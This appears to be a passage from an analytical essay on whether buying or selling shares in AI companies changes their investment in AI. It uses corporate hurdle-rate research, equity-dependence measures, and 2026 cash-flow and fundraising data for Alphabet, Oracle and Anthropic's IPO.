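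Any divestment campaign against AI companies would need the same check as the fossil-fuel pledges. Suppose a university with a $10 billion endowment keeps half of it in an S&P 500 fund and promises to sell its Nvidia shares, which make up about 8% of the index. It would be selling $400 million of shares, though a headline might describe it as a $10 billion institution divesting from AI. If Nvidia is worth $4 trillion, the university would be selling 0.01% of the company, which would lower the share price by 0.01% if M is 1. Sales by a hundred such universities would lower it by 1%.

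## Judging whether companies invest more when their shares are dearer

A purchase that raises a company's market value speeds up AI only if the company then invests more. In the formula, k is the total extra investment for each dollar of added market value. Companies invest every year, so k depends on how long the price stays up. If a company spends an extra cent a year for each added dollar, k is 1 cent for a rise that lasts one year and 5 cents for a rise that lasts five.

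### Why managers might ignore the share price

Managers decide whether to fund a project by comparing its expected return with a hurdle rate, the minimum return they will accept. In textbook theory that rate is the company's cost of capital, but in practice managers choose it themselves. If they keep it at 15% whatever the share price, a lower cost of capital won't lead them to approve more projects.

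The other reason is the war-chest argument, that a company with plenty of cash doesn't have to sell shares. It can spend its savings when its shares are cheap, and when they are expensive it can sell some and put the money in government bonds instead of building anything.

### The hurdle rates companies use

Managers of listed companies sometimes mention their hurdle rate, or what they think their cost of capital is, on regular calls with analysts and investors. Gormsen and Huber (2025), in *Corporate Discount Rates*, used transcripts of these calls from 2002 to 2021. Their research assistants spent about two and a half years reading 74,000 paragraphs, and at least two people read each one. They recorded a hurdle rate only if a manager explicitly stated it as a rule for investing. In 2014, for example, the software company Intuit put its cost of capital at 9–9.5% and its hurdle rate at 15%.

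They found 2,728 hurdle rates from 1,284 companies. The hurdle rates averaged 15.7%, while companies' own estimates of their cost of capital averaged 8.4%. Part of the gap arises because many companies leave some head-office costs out of their project forecasts and demand a higher return to cover them. Among companies that included all these costs, the average hurdle rate was 11.5%.

A company that always set its hurdle rate three points above its cost of capital would still accept more projects whenever that cost fell, so a high hurdle rate doesn't by itself make k zero. The bigger problem is that companies hardly change their hurdle rates for years.

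| Time between two observations of the same company | Change in hurdle rate for each 1-point change in cost of capital | Companies whose hurdle rate had changed at all |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 years | About 0 | 17% |
| 3–4 years | 0.25 points | 33% |
| 12 years or more | 0.6 points | About 75% |

In *Firms' Discount Rates and Investment* (2025), an overview of their work, Gormsen and Huber describe the response beyond five years as close to one-to-one. That is generous, because their best estimate is still only 0.6 after 12 years, although their data can't rule out a full response by then.

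Managers generally notice when their cost of capital changes. About 70% of companies had revised their own estimate of it within two years. The finance chief of Ball, a packaging company, said people sometimes asked him why it kept a hurdle rate of 9% when its cost of capital was below 6%. Among companies that explained a gap like this on a call, 59% argued that a high, steady hurdle rate creates value for shareholders, and 33% said that it allows for risk.

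Companies with little competition can do this more easily. As the cost of capital fell over the two decades after 2000–2002, companies that had high market power in those years kept their hurdle rates fairly stable, while those with little market power lowered theirs. If the largest technology companies also keep their hurdle rates stable, their k should be lower than average.

When a company's hurdle rate rises by one point, its net investment the next year falls by about 0.8% of the value of its plant and equipment. But the cost of capital has only a weak effect on hurdle rates. In a standard model, a one-point fall in the cost of capital raises yearly investment by 2% of a company's capital. When Gormsen and Huber add realistic hurdle rates and the slow response in the table, the increase is about zero in the first two years, 0.25% after three or four years and 0.5% after seven to eleven.

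We can calculate k from these figures. Suppose a company with no debt has a market value of $100 billion and owns $25 billion of plant and equipment. Extra demand for its shares adds 1%, or $1 billion, to its value. If the gap between its cost of capital and its growth rate is 4%, its cost of capital falls by 4 basis points. In the standard model, it then invests another $20 million a year, so k is 2 cents a year. With realistic hurdle rates, it invests nothing extra for two years, then about $2.5 million a year (a k of 0.25 cents), and eventually $5 million a year (0.5 cents). Over five years, k totals about 1 cent.

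The average response is still the best guide to a small purchase's expected effect, even though hardly any manager will reconsider a 15% hurdle rate because the cost of capital fell by a tenth of a basis point. As with share prices that move in whole cents, a tiny fall in the cost of capital has a tiny chance of changing the decision.

### Why green companies think their capital is cheap

Another study of the same kind of calls, *Climate Capitalists* (Gormsen, Huber and Oh, 2024), matched 729 American and European companies' estimates of their own cost of capital with their environmental ratings. Until 2016, green companies (those with better ratings) and brown companies gave similar figures. After that, green companies' estimates were lower by one percentage point on average, and by two points in 2023. This looks incompatible with the small effects in models of divestment, since one point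 is about 230 times the 0.44 basis points that Berk and van Binsbergen calculated.

Both findings could be right, because the studies measured different things. Berk and van Binsbergen calculated the return investors demand, while Gormsen and colleagues recorded what managers believe investors demand. A company can't look up its cost of capital, so its finance department has to estimate it, and managers at a green company could find research to support widely different estimates. When Gormsen and colleagues put the results of 19 recent papers on a common scale, the estimates ranged from brown companies paying 3.8 percentage points more for capital than green ones to paying 7.1 points less.

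The gap may also have causes other than investors' purchases. Managers may expect stricter climate laws, which would make brown projects riskier, or they may simply favour green ones. Gormsen and colleagues don't try to identify the cause. The gap grew with the assets of sustainable funds, with a correlation of 0.95, but it would also correlate strongly with anything else that rose steadily after 2016.

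Green companies' hurdle rates seem to have fallen within a few years too. In the American data, the gap between the greenest and brownest companies widened by more than three percentage points after 2016, although this estimate is imprecise. If hurdle rates usually take a decade to follow the cost of capital, such a fast change suggests managers were also responding to something else, such as a belief that green projects had become safer.

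Finally, far more money may have moved than Berk and van Binsbergen assumed. They put the share of wealth held by investors who avoid brown shares at 2%. By a broad count, sustainable funds now hold about 25% of the world's professionally managed assets. Using 25% in the divestment formula raises the estimated effect from 0.44 basis points to about 7. If M is 1, the effect is at least 100 basis points, which would explain the whole one-point gap. But this assumes that all these funds sold every brown share, and many did not. Under a narrower definition, sustainable funds held only about $3 trillion in 2023. Their trades probably explain some of the gap, but not most.

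A donor who buys AI shares is unlikely to change managers' beliefs in this way. The green companies' one-point advantage came alongside years of public attention to climate change, and a quiet purchase of Nvidia shares brings no such attention. The result is more relevant to a large, visible shift of investors towards or away from AI, which might influence managers more than its effect on the share price would suggest.

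### Companies that have to sell shares

A company's share price affects its investment more when it has no spare cash. Suppose such a company's shares are really worth $100 each but sell for $80. To raise $80 million, it must sell a million shares, giving the buyers about $100 million of value. Its existing owners lose nearly $20 million on the sale, so a project with a net present value of $10 million isn't worth funding. If the share price rises to $95, the company needs to sell only about 842,000 shares. The loss falls to about $4 million, and the project can go ahead.

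Baker, Stein and Wurgler (2003), in *When Does the Market Matter?*, tested whether this happens. They measured how much each company depended on selling shares with an index adapted from earlier work by Steven Kaplan and Luigi Zingales, who had studied the finances of 49 manufacturers in detail:

Dependence = 3.139 × debt ratio − 1.002 × cash flow − 39.368 × dividends − 1.315 × cash

The debt ratio is debt divided by debt plus shareholders' equity, as recorded in the company's accounts. The other three amounts are fractions of total assets. A company with a debt ratio of 10%, cash flow of 20%, dividends of 2% and cash of 30% scores about −1.1. A company with a debt ratio of 50%, cash flow of −10%, no dividends and cash of 10% scores about 1.5, so it counts as much more dependent.

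The data cover listed companies from 1980 to 1999, with 52,101 yearly observations. Baker and colleagues sorted the companies into five equal groups by their dependence scores and measured how each group's capital spending followed its market value, after accounting for cash flow. They divided both spending and market value by the company's assets, so the results can be read as cents of spending in the next year per dollar of market value. The figure rose from 1.2 cents for the least dependent group to 3.3 cents for the most dependent.

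Capital spending includes data centres but excludes most of what a company pays its researchers. The average company's response was 2.1 cents for capital spending alone and 2.8 cents with research and development included. For a company whose dependence was one standard deviation above average, the combined response was 1.3 cents higher, at 4.1 cents.

These figures probably overstate k. Share prices rise when a company's prospects improve, and better prospects are a good reason to invest more even if the company ignores its share price. Baker and colleagues therefore also looked at how each share performed over the following three years, since shares that do badly are more likely to have been overpriced. Companies tended to invest more before their shares did badly, and this pattern was stronger among companies that depended on selling shares. This supports the idea that the price itself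 matters, but it doesn't show how much of the 3.3 cents the price caused.

Later research used share price changes that had nothing to do with companies' prospects. One analysis of American companies from 1996 to 2011 found that companies cut investment when their competitors' shares fell for such unrelated reasons, even though these falls don't directly affect their own cost of raising money. The likely reason is that managers treat share prices as information about their market and can't always tell when a price is misleading. Managers at companies with plenty of cash could make this mistake too. If AI shares rise, they may conclude that investors know something about future demand for AI, and build more. So k may be above zero even at companies that never sell shares.

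One complication in applying the 2003 results to AI developers is that the index can misjudge a start-up. Suppose a company has no debt, pays no dividends, loses 40% of its assets a year and has just raised enough money for cash to make up 80% of its assets. It scores about −0.7, well below the median of about 0.3, although it will run out of cash in two years. Baker and colleagues also found that younger companies, and those in industries with volatile cash flows, respond more strongly to their share prices. Both findings suggest such a start-up is more dependent on equity than its score implies.

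The other complication is that, in the model, only underpricing affects investment. A company with overpriced shares sells as many as it can but doesn't build anything extra, because it can keep the money in the bank. If AI shares are already too expensive, one more buyer might add to a developer's savings rather than its computing. In reality, shareholders may expect a company that raises billions to do something with the money. In another model mentioned in the paper, companies can't just save the proceeds of overpriced shares and instead use them to buy other companies.

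### Could dearer capital make things worse?

The formula assumes that a lower share price means less of the activity an investor dislikes. Two lines of research on divestment question this.

In *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing*, Hartzmark and Shue (2026) studied how a company's emissions change with its cost of capital. Cheaper capital made almost no difference to the emissions of green companies, which have few to cut, while more expensive capital made brown companies dirtier. According to The Evidence-Based Investor, a website about investing, a one-percentage-point rise in a brown company's cost of capital is associated with an extra 6.2 tonnes of emissions per $1 million of sales. With two other measures of the cost of capital, the increase is four to five tonnes.

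A plausible explanation is that cleaner equipment costs money now and pays off slowly, so a company short of money keeps running its old plants. But total emissions can fall even when emissions per dollar of sales rise. If more expensive capital raises a company's emissions per dollar of sales by 2% and cuts its sales by 5%, its total emissions fall by about 3%.

Neither the data nor the theory is about AI, so applying them to an AI developer requires inference. A developer short of money might cut work that brings in no revenue soon, which could include safety research, and release products earlier to get cash. Making its capital dearer could do harm in this way, but would not necessarily speed up progress. For a power company, the harmful choice is to keep burning coal in an old plant, which is cheap. For an AI developer, training a larger model is one of the most expensive things it can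 do, so a shortage of money should slow it down. Hartzmark and Shue's result is therefore a better reason to worry about how a developer short of money would behave than to expect k to be negative.

The other argument is about managers' pay. Davies and Van Wesep (2018), in *The unintended consequences of divestment*, point out that most pay packages reward managers for long-run profits and for the return on the company's shares, not for a high share price as such. A boycott that temporarily lowers the share price can therefore make a manager richer. If a company gives its chief executive $1 million of shares each year, she gets 10,000 shares at $100 each. If a boycott lowers the price to $80, she gets 12,500, which are worth $1.25 million if the price later recovers to $100. Share options, which let her buy shares at the price on the day she receives the options, have a similar effect.

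A fall in the share price hurts an executive who already owns many shares and wants to sell them soon. Davies and Van Wesep examined executives at companies that divestment campaigns were likely to target in 2015. For most of them, even large movements in the share price would not have affected their wealth. Of the rest, a substantial majority would have gained from divestment.

This is good evidence against the idea that a boycott frightens managers into giving up a profitable business. It is less relevant to k, which also depends on how cheaply the company can raise money. In a 2015 draft, Davies and Van Wesep acknowledge that they leave out the cost of capital and its effect on growth. They also leave out stigma.

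The argument also seems weaker for an AI developer short of money, although this too is inference. Its founders often own large stakes, and a low price in the next funding round would leave them with a smaller part of the company. A low price also means that paying employees in shares reduces everyone else's stake by more. If the developer promises an engineer $1 million of shares, it must give her 12,500 shares at $80 instead of 10,000 at $100. Its managers would therefore have good reasons to want a high price now. Managers at a rich company that never sells shares could more easily wait for the price to recover, which is another reason to expect a low k there.

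### Choosing a value for k

The ranges below are for companies in general, in cents of extra investment per dollar of added market value. The five-year figures assume the share price stays up for all five years.

| Type of company | k for one year | k over five years | Where the range comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash-rich | 0 to 1.2 cents | 0 to 6 cents | The low end assumes that managers never change their hurdle rate. The high end is Baker and colleagues' figure for the least dependent companies. |
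| Dependent on selling shares | 1.1 to 4.1 cents | About 5 to 20 cents | The low end assumes that the share price causes only a third of the 3.3 cents for the most dependent companies. The high end adds research and development, for a company one standard deviation more dependent than average, and treats the whole link as causal. |

For cash-rich companies, 1 cent over five years is a reasonable central estimate because it matches the calculation from Gormsen and Huber's hurdle rates. For dependent companies, 10 cents is a rougher judgement that treats a little over half of the 3.3 cents as causal. If M is 1, a foundation that buys $1 billion of existing shares and keeps them for five years would add about $10 million to a cash-rich company's investment, or $100 million to a dependent company's. Only part of that added investment would go into AI.

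## Measuring how much AI companies depend on their share price

A listed company's accounts help show whether its five-year k is likely closer to 1 cent or 10 cents. The dependence index that Baker and colleagues used isn't enough by itself. It has no term for capital spending, so a very profitable company can score as cash-rich while spending more on data centres than its business brings in.

### Reading the cash flow statement

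Listed American companies publish a cash flow statement every quarter. These lines matter most:

- operating cash flow, which is the cash the business brings in after its running costs
- capital spending, usually labelled "purchases of property and equipment", which includes data centres, servers and chips
- share buybacks
- money from selling new shares
- money from new debt
- share-based pay, the value of the shares a company gives its staff

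Free cash flow is operating cash flow minus capital spending. A company with positive free cash flow can pay for its capital spending from its own business, while one with negative free cash flow has to use savings, borrow or sell shares.

Alphabet and Oracle, a software company that now rents out computing to AI developers, both have negative free cash flow. The Alphabet figures below come from Rijo's *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (2026). Most of the Oracle figures come from the company, and the data on its capital spending come from The Star's *Oracle's AI spending blows past estimates, raising worries over growing debt* (2026).

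| | Alphabet, July–September 2026 | Oracle, year to May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | $42.3 billion | $32.0 billion |
| Capital spending | $51.4 billion | $55.7 billion |
| Free cash flow | −$9.1 billion | −$23.7 billion |
| Capital spending as a percentage of operating cash flow | 121% | 174% |
| New debt | $28.7 billion | $43 billion |
| New shares sold | $12.4 billion | $5 billion |

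Alphabet's column covers a quarter and Oracle's covers a year, so only the percentages are comparable.

A single quarter's cash flow can be misleading. Alphabet's operating cash flow fell 13% from a year earlier in the latest quarter, partly because the company paid large tax bills and built up inventory. Over the first nine months of 2026, its operations generated $127 billion in cash and it spent $132 billion on property and equipment, so it was much closer to balance than in the latest quarter.

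Paying staff in shares makes a company's cash flow look stronger. Alphabet gave its staff $8.6 billion of shares in the quarter, which didn't reduce its operating cash flow because no cash left the company. If Alphabet had paid the same amount in cash, its free cash flow would have been about −$17.7 billion.

Oracle's capital spending understates how much it is building, because some customers buy the chips themselves and supply them to Oracle, and others pay for them in advance. In June 2026, Oracle put the customer-supplied and prepaid chips in its large AI contracts at $75 billion. Oracle doesn't have to raise that money, but some of the customers who provide it depend on investors too.

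### From profits to outside money

Rijo's growth rates imply that Alphabet spent about $13 billion on property and equipment in the third quarter of 2024. Two years later, it spent nearly four times as much. Its twelve-month free cash flow fell from about $73 billion to $19.7 billion in the year to September 2026. It was still buying back shares in the third quarter of 2025 but bought none in the same quarter of 2026.

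In June 2026, Alphabet (2026) announced a plan to raise $80 billion by selling shares. It would sell $15 billion of ordinary shares through banks, and another $15 billion of preferred shares, which pay a dividend and must convert into ordinary shares by about May 2029. Berkshire Hathaway agreed to buy $10 billion of shares privately. The remaining $40 billion would come from at-the-market sales, which Alphabet expected to start in the third quarter.

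*Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) gives the amount raised in June as $84.8 billion. That figure seems to include the whole at-the-market programme, which hadn't started yet. If so, Alphabet received about $45 billion in June and another $12.4 billion between July and September.

About $30 billion of the $80 billion Alphabet planned to raise was for taxes on employees' shares. Employees owe income tax on their shares when they vest, or become theirs. Alphabet holds back some of the shares and pays the tax in cash, which it planned to replace by selling new shares. Morningstar's *Alphabet raises $80 billion for AI efforts* treats this as an administrative change and counts only the other $50 billion as relevant to investors.

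$80 billion is the better number for estimating the effect on AI spending. Alphabet would otherwise have paid those taxes from its cash, so selling the shares leaves it with $30 billion more for other things, including data centres.

Even so, Alphabet seems to have raised about twice as much from lenders as from selling new shares. It borrowed over $85 billion in the year before the June announcement and another $28.7 billion in the third quarter.

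Oracle has shifted its fundraising from debt towards shares. In the year to May 2026, it raised $43 billion from debt and $5 billion from new shares. In about the first five months of its next financial year, it raised $10 billion from debt and $30 billion from shares.

Oracle also depends more on outside money. In June it expected to spend up to $95 billion on property and equipment in the year to May 2027, with customers repaying up to $25 billion. If its operating cash flow stayed at $32 billion, it would need another $38 billion, more than half of its spending after those repayments. It planned to raise about $40 billion.

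### Companies that buy their own shares

A higher share price makes it more expensive for a company to buy back its own shares. If it spends $10 billion at $100 a share, it can cancel 100 million shares. At $110, it can cancel only about 91 million. The higher price brings the company no extra cash, and its remaining owners end up with a slightly smaller part of the company than they would have had at $100.

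A higher share price gives managers a reason to choose a new project over a buyback, as in the 8% example in the first section. But Gormsen and Huber's evidence on hurdle rates suggests that managers respond slowly, if at all.

Many companies use buybacks mainly to cancel out the shares they give their staff, so the buyback figure can overstate how much spare cash they have. A better measure is the number of new shares a company sells, plus those it gives its staff, minus those it buys back. If the total is above zero, the company is a net issuer, and a higher share price helps it. Alphabet bought back no shares in the third quarter of 2026, so it was a net issuer that quarter.

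### Routes from share price to spending

A company depends on its share price most directly when it sells new shares. On 2 November 2026, Oracle priced a sale of 86.2 million shares at $116 each to raise $10 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Prices $20 Billion in Stock and Senior Notes* (2026). This was 11.2% below the last closing price of $130.67, at which Oracle could have raised the same amount by selling about 76.5 million shares.

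That difference matters to Oracle's shareholders, but it wouldn't have paid for any more computing, because Oracle had set out to raise a fixed sum. Alphabet also announced its plan as a dollar amount. When a company first decides how much money it needs, a higher share price lets it sell fewer shares and may leave its building plans unchanged.

A company that sells a fixed number of shares raises more cash when its share price is higher. Suppose a company worth $4 trillion sells 2% of its shares for $80 billion. If its share price is 1% higher, its market value rises by $40 billion and the sale brings in another $800 million, or 2 cents per dollar of added value. For a company worth $400 billion that sells $30 billion of shares, the figure is 7.5 cents. These are upper limits for share sales the company had already planned, reached only if it spends all the extra cash. The company could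 also respond to a higher price by selling more shares than it had planned, which is harder to predict.

Borrowing depends on the share price less directly. Selling shares on good terms makes it easier for a company to keep an investment-grade credit rating, which marks a borrower as fairly safe. In February 2026, Oracle (2026) planned to raise $45–50 billion that year through a mix of debt and shares to keep such a rating.

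Oracle's borrowing was expensive by November. It sold $10 billion of notes, a form of debt, alongside its shares, and the notes carry interest rates from 7% to 8.65%. The interest comes to about $777 million a year, and each percentage point off the rate would have saved $100 million a year.

We shouldn't attribute all of Oracle's high interest rates to its low share price. Lenders and shareholders were looking at the same company and the same debts, so the same worries could explain both. A donor who buys Oracle shares raises the price a little without changing the debts, which gives lenders much less reason to lower their rates.

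Share-based pay is a large expense for Alphabet, rising from $6.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $8.6 billion a year later. If Alphabet sets these awards in dollars, a 1% higher share price would save other shareholders about $86 million a quarter but wouldn't give the company any cash.

Alphabet's sales of new shares to cover staff taxes are even less sensitive to the share price. If the price rises by 10%, the tax on shares it has already promised to staff rises by about 10% too, so it has to sell the same number of new shares to pay it. The share price's effect on staff pay matters much more to a company that would struggle to pay competitive salaries in cash.

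Finally, a company can use new shares to buy another company. Oracle's November offering raised cash, but Oracle listed acquisitions among the possible uses. If it had instead bought a $10 billion company directly with shares, it would have needed the same 86.2 million shares.

Buying a company that already owns data centres doesn't add any computing power. It speeds up AI development only if the buyer builds more than the old owners would have, or if the old owners put the proceeds into something that speeds it up. An acquisition can therefore look like a huge investment in AI but add very little, so it makes sense to give acquisitions a low weight.

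### What the autumn 2026 sell-off can test

*Oracle Just Promised $30 Billion in Free Cash Flow* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that Oracle's shares had lost half their value by late October. Oracle also relied heavily on outside money, so if a lower share price quickly reduces AI spending, Oracle is a good place to look for that effect.

| | What Oracle expected in June 2026 | What had happened by late November |
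|---|---|---|
| Money raised in the year to May 2027 | About $40 billion | $40 billion |
| Further debt in calendar 2026 | None | $10 billion |
| Capital spending | Up to $95 billion in the year to May 2027 | Oracle expected spending to peak in that year and the next |

Oracle raised all the money it had planned to, even though its shares were cheap and its debt was expensive. It also borrowed sooner than it expected. It seems to have changed how it finances construction rather than cut back.

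The clearest change came on 28 October, when Oracle promised to raise no more than $20 billion in new money from capital markets through fiscal 2030, not counting the refinancing of old debt. It raised the full amount within days. For the rest of its funding, it is relying on advance payments and hardware from customers, and on credit from suppliers (vendor financing). Oracle stated in November that it had all the funding it needed for its contract with OpenAI.

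If Oracle keeps the promise, its share price can't affect its spending through new share sales until 2030. But its June forecast that it would take on no more debt that year held for less than five months, so investors have some reason to doubt the promise.

The limit could still reduce spending later in the decade. BNN Bloomberg's *Oracle plans to raise US$20B through bonds and stock sales* (2026) reports a forecast that Oracle's spending will peak this financial year and next. Oracle may have scaled back its plans for 2029 and 2030 because raising money is expensive, or it may just expect to have finished building for its signed contracts by then. To tell which, we would need a forecast for those years from before the shares fell.

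Those contracts probably explain why Oracle kept building. By the end of August its customers had committed to $664 billion of future purchases, up from $638 billion three months earlier. A company with such commitments has to build at almost any share price. Any effect of a low price should show up in the contracts the company turns down over the next few years, so a test lasting a few months would miss it.

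The growing order book also suggests that Oracle's shares didn't fall for lack of current demand. But investors may have expected demand to weaken because they doubted that customers such as OpenAI would be able to pay for everything they had ordered. Demand for Oracle's computing is therefore hard to separate from AI developers' ability to raise money, since Oracle's revenue depends partly on its customers' fundraising.

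Some delays in this period had causes other than money. In September, a source said that Oracle had triggered "force majeure", a contract clause for events outside a party's control, because of power delays at one of its data centre projects. A researcher who only counted late data centres could easily blame the stock market for delays caused by a shortage of electricity.

Alphabet's shares fell more than 11% in after-hours trading on 28 October, after its quarterly results, cutting its market value by more than $280 billion. Google Cloud's revenue had doubled to $30.7 billion, so customers still wanted AI computing. Luke Lango, an independent analyst quoted by Gerut, described the trouble as a "how do we pay for it" problem. But Google Search revenue had grown 12%, below the 15% analysts expected, and David Wagner of Aptus Capital Advisors pointed to investors' fear that AI was eating into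 the search business. The fall therefore reflected worries about both funding and future profits.

Alphabet confirmed its spending plan for 2026 in those same results. The confirmation came before the fall, so it couldn't have been a response to it, which weakens it as evidence for the war-chest view. The plan had grown since the spring, from $180–190 billion to roughly $195–205 billion. Gerut reports that spending is expected to reach $300 billion in 2027. Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, promised more details with the fourth-quarter results, which will be a fairer test of the war-chest view.

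Even that test may not detect a realistic k. Suppose the $280 billion fall lasts for five years. If k is 1 cent over that time, Alphabet will invest $2.8 billion less, or about $560 million a year. If k is 10 cents, it will invest $5.6 billion less a year. Alphabet gives its yearly forecast as a range $10 billion wide, so either cut could fit within that range. If a company keeps its forecast after its shares crash, that can rule out only a very large and fast response.

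### Where the war-chest argument still fits

The original argument no longer applies to Alphabet. Its operating cash flow was about $180 billion in the year to September 2026, so if it spends $300 billion in 2027 and its cash flow doesn't grow, it will have to find about $120 billion elsewhere.

A weaker version of the argument is still somewhat persuasive, because Alphabet can borrow. In June its total debt was just over $100 billion, less than one year's operating cash flow. It said it sold shares to fund its investments "in a balanced way" and keep its finances healthy, which suggests it had other options. If its shares had been 10% cheaper, it would probably have sold more of them or borrowed more, and built nearly the same number of data centres.

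A k of 2 or 3 cents over five years seems reasonable for Alphabet, though this is a judgement rather than a measurement. It is higher than the central estimate of 1 cent for cash-rich companies because Alphabet now sells shares instead of buying them, but it is well within the range of 0 to 6 cents for those companies.

The war-chest argument doesn't fit Oracle, which can't pay for its construction from its own business and borrows at high interest rates. A k of 5 to 10 cents is more plausible for Oracle, towards the lower end if it keeps its promise to raise no more money. Its existing contracts also leave it little freedom to build less in the next year or two.

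The argument best fits a company that has positive free cash flow after subtracting share-based pay, and that buys back more shares than it issues without borrowing more each year to pay for them. Microsoft, Amazon and Meta each have to be checked against these conditions using their own accounts. A resemblance to Alphabet or an old reputation for being rich in cash isn't enough, since Alphabet's own position changed within about a year.

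Nvidia needs a slightly different check because it sells chips to the companies that build data centres. Even with plenty of cash, it could sell fewer chips if those companies couldn't raise money. Buying Nvidia's shares does little to help them, so a donor should estimate k from Nvidia's own spending rather than from the whole industry's dependence on investors.

Specialised companies that rent out AI computing, such as CoreWeave, are the least likely to manage without outside investors, because they have no large older business to pay for their data centres. The interest rate on their new debt and the date when their old debt falls due may be better measures of this dependence than their cash in the bank. A company with $5 billion in cash and $8 billion of debt to repay next year will probably need investors again soon.

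## Estimating how much money from new shares is additional

When a company sells new shares, f is close to 1, so the result depends mostly on r, the fraction of the buyer's money that other investors would have supplied without her. Impact investors, who want to do social good as well as earn a return, face the same problem and call it additionality. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Unpacking the Impact in Impact Investing* counts an investment as having an impact only if the company gets more capital, or cheaper capital, than it otherwise would have.

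Buying new shares can make capital cheaper for a company, because the next investor might have paid less. Suppose a buyer pays $100 each for a million new shares that the next investor would have bought at $95. Without the first buyer, the company would have raised $95 million instead of $100 million, so r, the fraction of the money it would have raised anyway, is 0.95.

### Money that other investors would refuse

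Berk and van Binsbergen are sceptical about divestment but think buying new shares can have a much greater effect. They recommend funding projects with a negative net present value, because ordinary investors won't. They think refusing to fund a profitable project achieves little, since other investors will step in. An AI developer that investors expect to be hugely profitable will therefore raise money with or without a particular donor.

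*The Allocation of Socially Responsible Capital* (Green and Roth, 2025) models competition among investors to own socially valuable companies. Green and Roth find strategies that have more impact and earn higher returns than the most common kinds of social investing. One reason this is possible is that an investor who outbids a like-minded rival for a popular company pays more and changes little. They also conclude that a company can sometimes do more good by raising its profits than by directly raising its social value. This makes sense if profits attract ordinary investors, because the company then no longer needs investors who care about its social value.

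Oehmke and Opp's *A Theory of Socially Responsible Investment* shows that a fund can make companies less harmful even when profit-seeking investors will supply unlimited money at the going rate. But the fund must be willing to accept lower returns, and must compare the harm with what would happen if it didn't invest. A donor who buys AI shares on the same terms as everyone else gives up no returns, so the company has little reason to treat her money differently.

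The weak point in Berk and van Binsbergen's argument is the assumption that other investors will buy the shares at almost the same price. This assumption is also why M is very low in their model. If other investors need a discount to buy more, the company raises a little less without the first buyer, and r is slightly below 1.

Cole, Jeng and colleagues (2023), in *What Do Impact Investors Do Differently?*, tested how often impact investors fund companies that others wouldn't, and found little sign of it. According to Rittenberg's review of the study for SSTI, an organisation whose members include some of these funds, the researchers checked whether an ordinary investor had joined the same funding rounds as the 277 impact funds in their sample. One had in 60% of the rounds. After also analysing who usually invests with whom, the researchers classed only about 12% of the impact investors as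 funding deals that ordinary investors would have passed up.

This test probably overstates r. An ordinary investor that put $4 million into a $10 million round might not have supplied the other $6 million. Rittenberg adds that an impact investor may have brought the ordinary one to the deal. On the other hand, companies funded only by impact investors were about 40% less likely to go public or be acquired, while companies with both kinds of investor did as well as those with only ordinary ones. That fits Berk and van Binsbergen's view that money is hardest to replace where financial prospects are poor. On that view, money would be much easier to replace at the leading AI developers, whose prospects are extremely good.

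### How to set r

How the company responds to demand for its shares matters more than how strong that demand is. Suppose a start-up wants to raise $100 million and one investor offers $10 million of it.

- If investors offer $150 million in total and the start-up accepts only $100 million, others would fill the gap, so r is 1.
- If investors offer $150 million and the start-up takes it all, the sale is just as popular, but r is 0.
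- If investors offer only $90 million, r is also 0, unless the start-up can find the missing money later.

A buyer who doesn't know which case applies can weight the cases by their probabilities. If there is a 70% chance that others would have replaced all her money and a 30% chance that they would have replaced none, r is 0.7. Money that others would have supplied a year later also counts as replaced, though her purchase still makes the spending happen sooner.

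| Sign | What it suggests | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Orders far exceed the shares on offer | High r | Investors ask for more than they want |
| The company turns money away | r close to 1 | The investors it turned away might have paid less |
| The company enlarges the sale or raises the price | Lower r | It may have started low on purpose |
| The company raises less than it wanted | r close to 0 | It may find the rest later |
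| Few investors take part | Low r | The company may have picked them from a long queue |
| The company has plenty of cash | Extra money may go unspent for years | Large bills may be on the way |

Cash in the bank affects spending rather than r. But the direct path in the formula assumes that the company spends what it receives, so a buyer also has to check whether it does.

### Anthropic's IPO: the case that one buyer made no difference

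By mid-November 2026, investors had ordered about six times as many shares as Anthropic was offering, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic's IPO is about six times oversubscribed, say sources* (2026). Bankers were warning some investors to expect fewer shares than they wanted, because Anthropic would put its existing backers first. Orders eventually reached nearly $500 billion, about $400 billion from institutions and close to $100 billion from individuals (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Drew Nearly $500 Billion in Orders*). Individuals could get at most about $16 billion of shares, not counting the banks' extra shares, so if one of them hadn't ordered, another would almost certainly have bought what she didn't.

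These orders weren't binding, and fund managers inflate them because they expect to receive only a fraction of what they order. Kedrosky (2026), in *Anthropic and the IPO Oversubscription Myth*, calls the resulting figures almost meaningless and says he once bid for the whole of Facebook's IPO. He also describes a study of 256 Hong Kong IPOs in which the most heavily ordered shares gained 60% on their first day, then fell by a fifth over the next six months. The least ordered shares lost 6.7% on their first day.

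That study partly undermines Kedrosky's claim. Order counts were a poor guide to a share's long-term value, but they did predict whether buyers would pay more than the offer price on the first day, which is closer to what r depends on. Anthropic's shares showed a milder version of this pattern. They closed 17% above the offer price on the first day and traded back near it on the second. If the roughly $400 billion of unfilled orders had all been real demand at $83, the price could hardly have fallen that far. Spare buyers could have replaced any ordinary investor, but their real demand was far less than $400 billion.

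Anthropic also didn't need the money immediately. Mowshowitz calculates from the October filing that it had raised $141 billion over its lifetime and still had $131 billion, and that its cash flow in the first half of 2026 was positive. The IPO and the private placement together added about $117 billion after fees, according to Zinner's account of the final prospectus. Even with no revenue, Anthropic could have used its existing cash to pay the roughly $70.7 billion in contractual commitments due in the twelve months after September 2026, and had about $60 billion left.

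### The case that demand changed the total

Anthropic first offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. It ended up selling 980 million at $83, as Krudy (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*.

| | Shares | Price | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First terms, middle of the range | 825 million | $74 | $61.1 billion |
| Final terms | 980 million | $83 | $81.3 billion |
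| Final terms with the banks' extra shares | 1,127 million | $83 | $93.5 billion |

The total rose by about $20 billion, not counting the banks' extra shares. Of this, $7.4 billion came from the higher price on the original 825 million shares and $12.9 billion from the 155 million added shares. Ehsan considers these changes a better sign of demand than the order count, because banks usually increase the size of a sale and price it above the range only when they expect demand to last beyond the first trade.

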